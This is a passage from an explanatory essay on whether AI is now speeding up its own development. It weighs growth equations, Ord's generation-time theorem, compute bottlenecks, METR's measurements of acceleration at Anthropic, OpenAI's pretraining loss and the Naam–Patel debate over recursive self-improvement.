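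The usual reply is that people with nothing to sell give the same warning. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* accepts that readers should distrust predictions from inside the companies, but notes that Hinton and Bengio, who work outside them, thought superintelligence might be as little as five years away. Good and Vinge described the danger long before anyone could profit from it. Company leaders have sometimes given up money too, as Amodei did when he held back Claude in 2022. Even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in its filing would have carried legal risk.

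These replies show that the warnings are not simply advertising, but not that the companies can be trusted to act on them. The companies' record on that is mixed. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. The next year, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to his company xAI. The governor vetoed it.

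Amodei now wants the law to require independent testing by evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company. With that access, they could find out when a training run had really been due to start.

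## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

For most of the years since Good's 1965 paper, nobody could test his claim that a better machine would lead to a still better one, because no machine did useful AI research. AI companies now use their own systems for part of that work, and they and outside evaluators have begun to publish measurements. The question is now how much faster AI improves as it becomes more capable.

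### What the exponent decides

Many recent models of the process start from the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ.

Here *A* is the capability of AI, *k* sets the basic pace, and the exponent *r* sets how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. Unlike Bostrom's formula, which kept effort and recalcitrance apart, this equation combines them in a single number that somebody could, in principle, estimate from data. If *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year, capability grows as follows:

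| *r* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 19 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 3,125 | Infinite |

If *r* is below one, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth slows. If *r* is exactly one, growth is exponential. If *r* is above one, capability becomes infinite on a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. After one year the highest of the three curves is about a fifth above the lowest, but after four years it is about 165 times as high. Measures of AI capability are rough, so a short run of data could fit all three.

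Ord derives *r* from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Twice as many researchers usually make fewer than twice as many discoveries, because they duplicate each other's work. An exponent λ, which is at most one, measures how much the extra researchers add. Ideas also become harder to find as a field advances, and an exponent β measures how quickly. Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and the two effects combine to give

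*r* = 1 + λ − β.

If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by about 52 per cent. If β is 0.4, then once efficiency has doubled, each further percentage gain takes about 32 per cent more work. The extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, so *r* is 1.2 and growth explodes. If the two values are swapped, *r* is 0.8 and growth fades. Like Solomonoff's 1985 model, this one adds researchers without making any of them more intelligent. Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

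### How long one round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in rounds. Somebody has to design a new system, train it and test it before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and in August 2026 he proved how much depends on it. Capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions both hold:

- the lengths of all the rounds, however many there are, add up to a finite total;
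- capability would pass every limit if the rounds went on for ever.

Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows without limit, as in the harmonic series that Yampolskiy used, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability by an enormous number. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years, and there is a singularity at the end of the second year even if every round adds only the same small amount of capability.

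Growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. In one of Ord's examples, capability rises by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continued, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, and it would still be finite on every later date. Anyone who relied on the simple equation would wrongly conclude from the rising growth rate that a singularity was coming.

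Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but improving the main training of a new model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI took over the slow human steps, settle into faster exponential growth once generation times could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

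The theorem rules out something that hardly anyone in the field literally expected. A steady tenfold speed-up could still be dangerous, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. The theorem is useful in practice because it identifies a quantity worth tracking, and Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times.

### Whether computing power holds research back

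Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the feedback loop in which AI designs better AI software from other loops, such as those in which AI designs better chips or better ways to manufacture them. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new factories. But automated researchers would need computing power for their experiments, and if a million of them shared the chips that now serve a few thousand people, most might spend their time waiting.

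How much a fixed supply of chips would slow AI research depends on whether thought can replace experiments. Researchers may need less computing power if they choose experiments carefully or test ideas on small models first. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used for information and physical goods. If the elasticity between computing power and research labour is above one, an explosion requires Ord's condition that λ exceeds β. If it is below one, the fixed supply of chips limits useful research effort, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as AI advanced. This is implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion without any help from AI.

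Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, then computing power and researchers are good substitutes.

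| What counts as an input, besides labour | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power for research | 2.58 | Labour can readily replace computing, so an explosion is possible |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Labour can hardly replace experiments, so an explosion is implausible |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because the largest models have grown so much that an experiment at nearly their size has become more expensive, even though each unit of computing has become cheaper.

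Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing each company used to train its models, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and the second estimate depends on that number. The first estimate uses better data but ignores the growth of the models, which made a large difference when Whitfill and Wu included it. Their data also end before AI did much of the research, and an AI much better than people at choosing small, informative experiments might need fewer large ones.

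### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision. The figure had been 1 per cent five months earlier, according to Chan and colleagues. They also cite OpenAI's statement in September that its systems routinely completed tasks that would take its staff days. AI's share of coding grew even faster. Claude's share of Anthropic's code was in the low single digits before the company launched its programming agent in February 2025, according to *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, a Hindustan Times reprint of an article from The Economist.

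The speed-up depends on more than AI's share of the work. If AI did 26 per cent of the research instantly and the rest went no faster than before, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they still direct, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent cannot continue at the same rate for long, since two more doublings would take it past 100 per cent. The last few tasks may be the hardest to hand over. The Economist's example was persuading the owner of an undigitised collection of scientific papers to sell it.

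METR tried to measure the speed of progress by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. In its assessment, published on 5 November, it estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main statistic: since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

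METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute more quickly. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the true speed-up could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, making later progress look fast by comparison. But the figure could become too low if AI took over more of the research.

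The estimate's largest weakness is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the deletions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

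Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.7 in its documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5. METR, which saw unpublished data, raised the estimate to 1.9 by including models the company had not released. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Anthropic had conflicting incentives, since its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down while the company prepared to sell shares.

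Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, and one of its own earlier trials shows why. In the trial, which Joel Becker and colleagues at METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks on software they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI tools for each task. According to the abstract, which appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the tools made the programmers 19 per cent slower, but the programmers believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but people have probably not become much better at judging their own speed. In May 2026 METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic for relying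 on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report.

Even accurate answers of this kind would not show how much faster the whole company is moving. If 55 per cent of the work went 12 times faster and the rest went no faster, the company would move only about twice as fast. The polls and METR's estimate could therefore both be roughly right.

### Task lengths and research budgets

METR also measures what AI systems can do alone. It rates a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

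The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short if METR's human testers, as a group, were slower or faster than typical people by as much as they differed from one another. The doubling time might also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis could not test.

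A longer time horizon shows that AI has become more capable, but not whether AI or people were responsible. It also measures only some of what research requires. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models did much worse when METR tested their judgement. METR's researchers considered none of the new AI tests that models designed for them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Choosing what to investigate next is more like designing a useful test than fixing a program.

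Ord compares a time horizon to the average time between a machine's failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. A model with an infinite horizon would never make a mistake on the kinds of task in METR's collection, but it might still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea.

A different METR measure comes closer to the quantity in the growth equation, because it measures how much research a given budget buys. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement for the same money. AI is cheaper below that budget, while people are cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made 82 recorded improvements since May 2024, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR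 estimated very roughly that each 1 per cent gain in speed cost $2,500 of human labour.

METR had six AI models start from the already highly tuned version of March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000. Of the best two, GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The apparent gains of two older models were noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so on this problem AI was more cost-effective than people only for small improvements. Several newer generations of models have appeared since, and the contest is a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements. But unlike task length, the expenditure horizon counts the cost of experiments as well as the cost of thinking, so a steady rise in it would be more informative than another doubling of the time horizon.

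### OpenAI's record of prediction

A language model is trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does this. On 22 November OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The company's run of mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at about 0.76. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely continuations, and the model at 0.76 was as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.1.

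Pretraining loss barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4, then fell steeply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that it had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would predict a slowdown.

This is strong evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that AI caused the change. The company attributes most of the acceleration to long-running research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If METR is right about what caused the twofold acceleration at Anthropic, the sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI is weaker evidence of self-improvement.

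Some of the apparent change may also come from how it was measured. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord worried about this, though TheZvi doubts it. OpenAI changed the way its models divide text into pieces when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, which might have hidden some progress and made the later acceleration look larger. That change could hardly explain the steep fall in 2026. The record also leaves out gains from training models to reason step by step, which produced most of OpenAI's progress while the loss stayed flat.

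OpenAI's Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce many improvements in quick succession in this main stage of training as soon as 2027. He compares this with mathematics, where results began to arrive suddenly once the models passed a certain level. He argues that deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, so there may be many left to find. He grants that the field depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests how much that could matter.

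### Naam's estimate and the replies

In an essay published on the blog Noahpinion on 27 September 2026, Naam argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, meaning that each gain in capability would lead, without further help, to another at least as large. On a simple reading of his figure, a 10 per cent improvement in AI now leads to only 1 or 2 per cent more through AI's work on itself, then to a fraction of that, and so on, for a total of between 11 and 12.5 per cent. Most of the progress would therefore still come from people and new hardware.

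Naam relied partly on OpenAI's internal records. From January to July 2026, the company's models completed, without human intervention, 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They were 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, whereas in METR's tests one leading model had been 80 per cent reliable on three-hour tasks. To do AI research alone, a system would have to string together many such tasks over weeks or months. Naam also argued that AI research has diminishing returns, with each further advance taking exponentially more computing power and money, and that there was no sign yet of faster overall progress.

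Naam repeated the comparison in November with newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, he put the 80 per cent level at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who may be new to the material, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but points out that the gap is much larger than tenfold.

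These figures are good evidence that AI cannot yet run a research programme by itself, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds research up. A scientist who has to correct an AI system every quarter of an hour may still get twice as much done, and METR concluded that AI had accelerated Anthropic's work mainly in this way. Naam had written that there was no sign of acceleration before METR's assessment appeared. He replied that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, and complained that the company had hidden the best evidence. He also cited the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that rising spending explained much of the faster progress and that ideas in AI research were probably becoming harder to find.

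Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who defends the opposite view. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because it rewards persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields, and because a computer can check the results. In every such field, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. An AI researcher that worked ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much in a week. Patel may well be right about work such as making a training program faster, where the result is a number. His argument applies less clearly to choosing a line of research that produces results only after a large, expensive experiment. Testing 50 times as many ideas would also require more chips.

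METR's estimate can be compared with Naam's using rough arithmetic. If each gain leads to another that is a fraction *s* of its size, the total gain is 1/(1 − *s*) times the original, and the loop runs away only if *s* reaches 1. Naam's figure implies that *s* is between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI would speed progress up by between 11 and 25 per cent. A doubling implies that *s* is 0.5, and METR's highest figure, a threefold speed-up, implies about 0.67. If AI really doubled the pace at Anthropic, the loop there is two and a half to five times as strong as Naam thought, but half as strong as it would need to be to run away. The comparison is uncertain because Naam may define the strength of the loop differently, and METR credited AI with only part of the acceleration. Still, the calculation shows that a doubling is compatible with a loop that never runs away.

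A single measurement of the speed-up cannot settle the dispute. If *s* were one or more, the speed-up would grow without limit, passing 2 on its way to 3, 5 and 10, and an evaluator who measured it early would find the same doubling. TheZvi extrapolates from METR's findings to full automation in less than a year, while Anthropic's Jack Clark gives a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Both forecasts are about when AI could do the research alone, and *s* could still be below one after that.

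The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, doubts that it matters much in practice whether AI is speeding up its own development. In three years AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. He argues that at the present pace AI will surpass people in most fields fairly soon. This is a fair point about where AI is heading, but the time people have to prepare depends on whether that pace changes.

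### What would decide the matter

The decisive evidence would be how quickly AI improves over several generations when AI does nearly all the research and the supply of computing power is held constant. If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and *r* is 1.2, the second takes about 10.4 months and the sixth takes six months. If *r* is 0.8, the second takes about 13.8 months and the sixth takes two years. The difference might be hard to distinguish from noise after two doublings, but it would be obvious after six.

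None of the 2026 measurements is such a test, because computing power, spending and AI's share of the work all rose together. The test also requires AI to be doing nearly all the research already. While AI is still taking over work from people, each task it takes over gives research a one-time speedup, so the pace can rise for a time even if *r* is below one. An acceleration in the next year or two would therefore be weaker evidence for Good's argument than it might seem. If the pace failed to rise even as AI's share grew from a quarter of the work to nearly all of it, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

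Companies could learn something sooner from a smaller experiment that randomly assigned research teams either the newest model or an older one, as METR randomised AI use in its study of programmers, and gave every team the same number of chips. If each new model raised the teams' output by a larger percentage than the last, returns would be growing. The comparison would have to include work that depends on judgement and count discoveries that improve the next model, since a team can produce far more code without learning anything useful.

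Ord warns that no finite run of results can prove that growth will continue, because a feedback loop that is strong today may weaken later. Governments do not need that proof. For practical purposes, Good would be right if six doublings in a row on the same chips each came sooner than the last, and Naam would be right if each took longer even though AI was doing the research.
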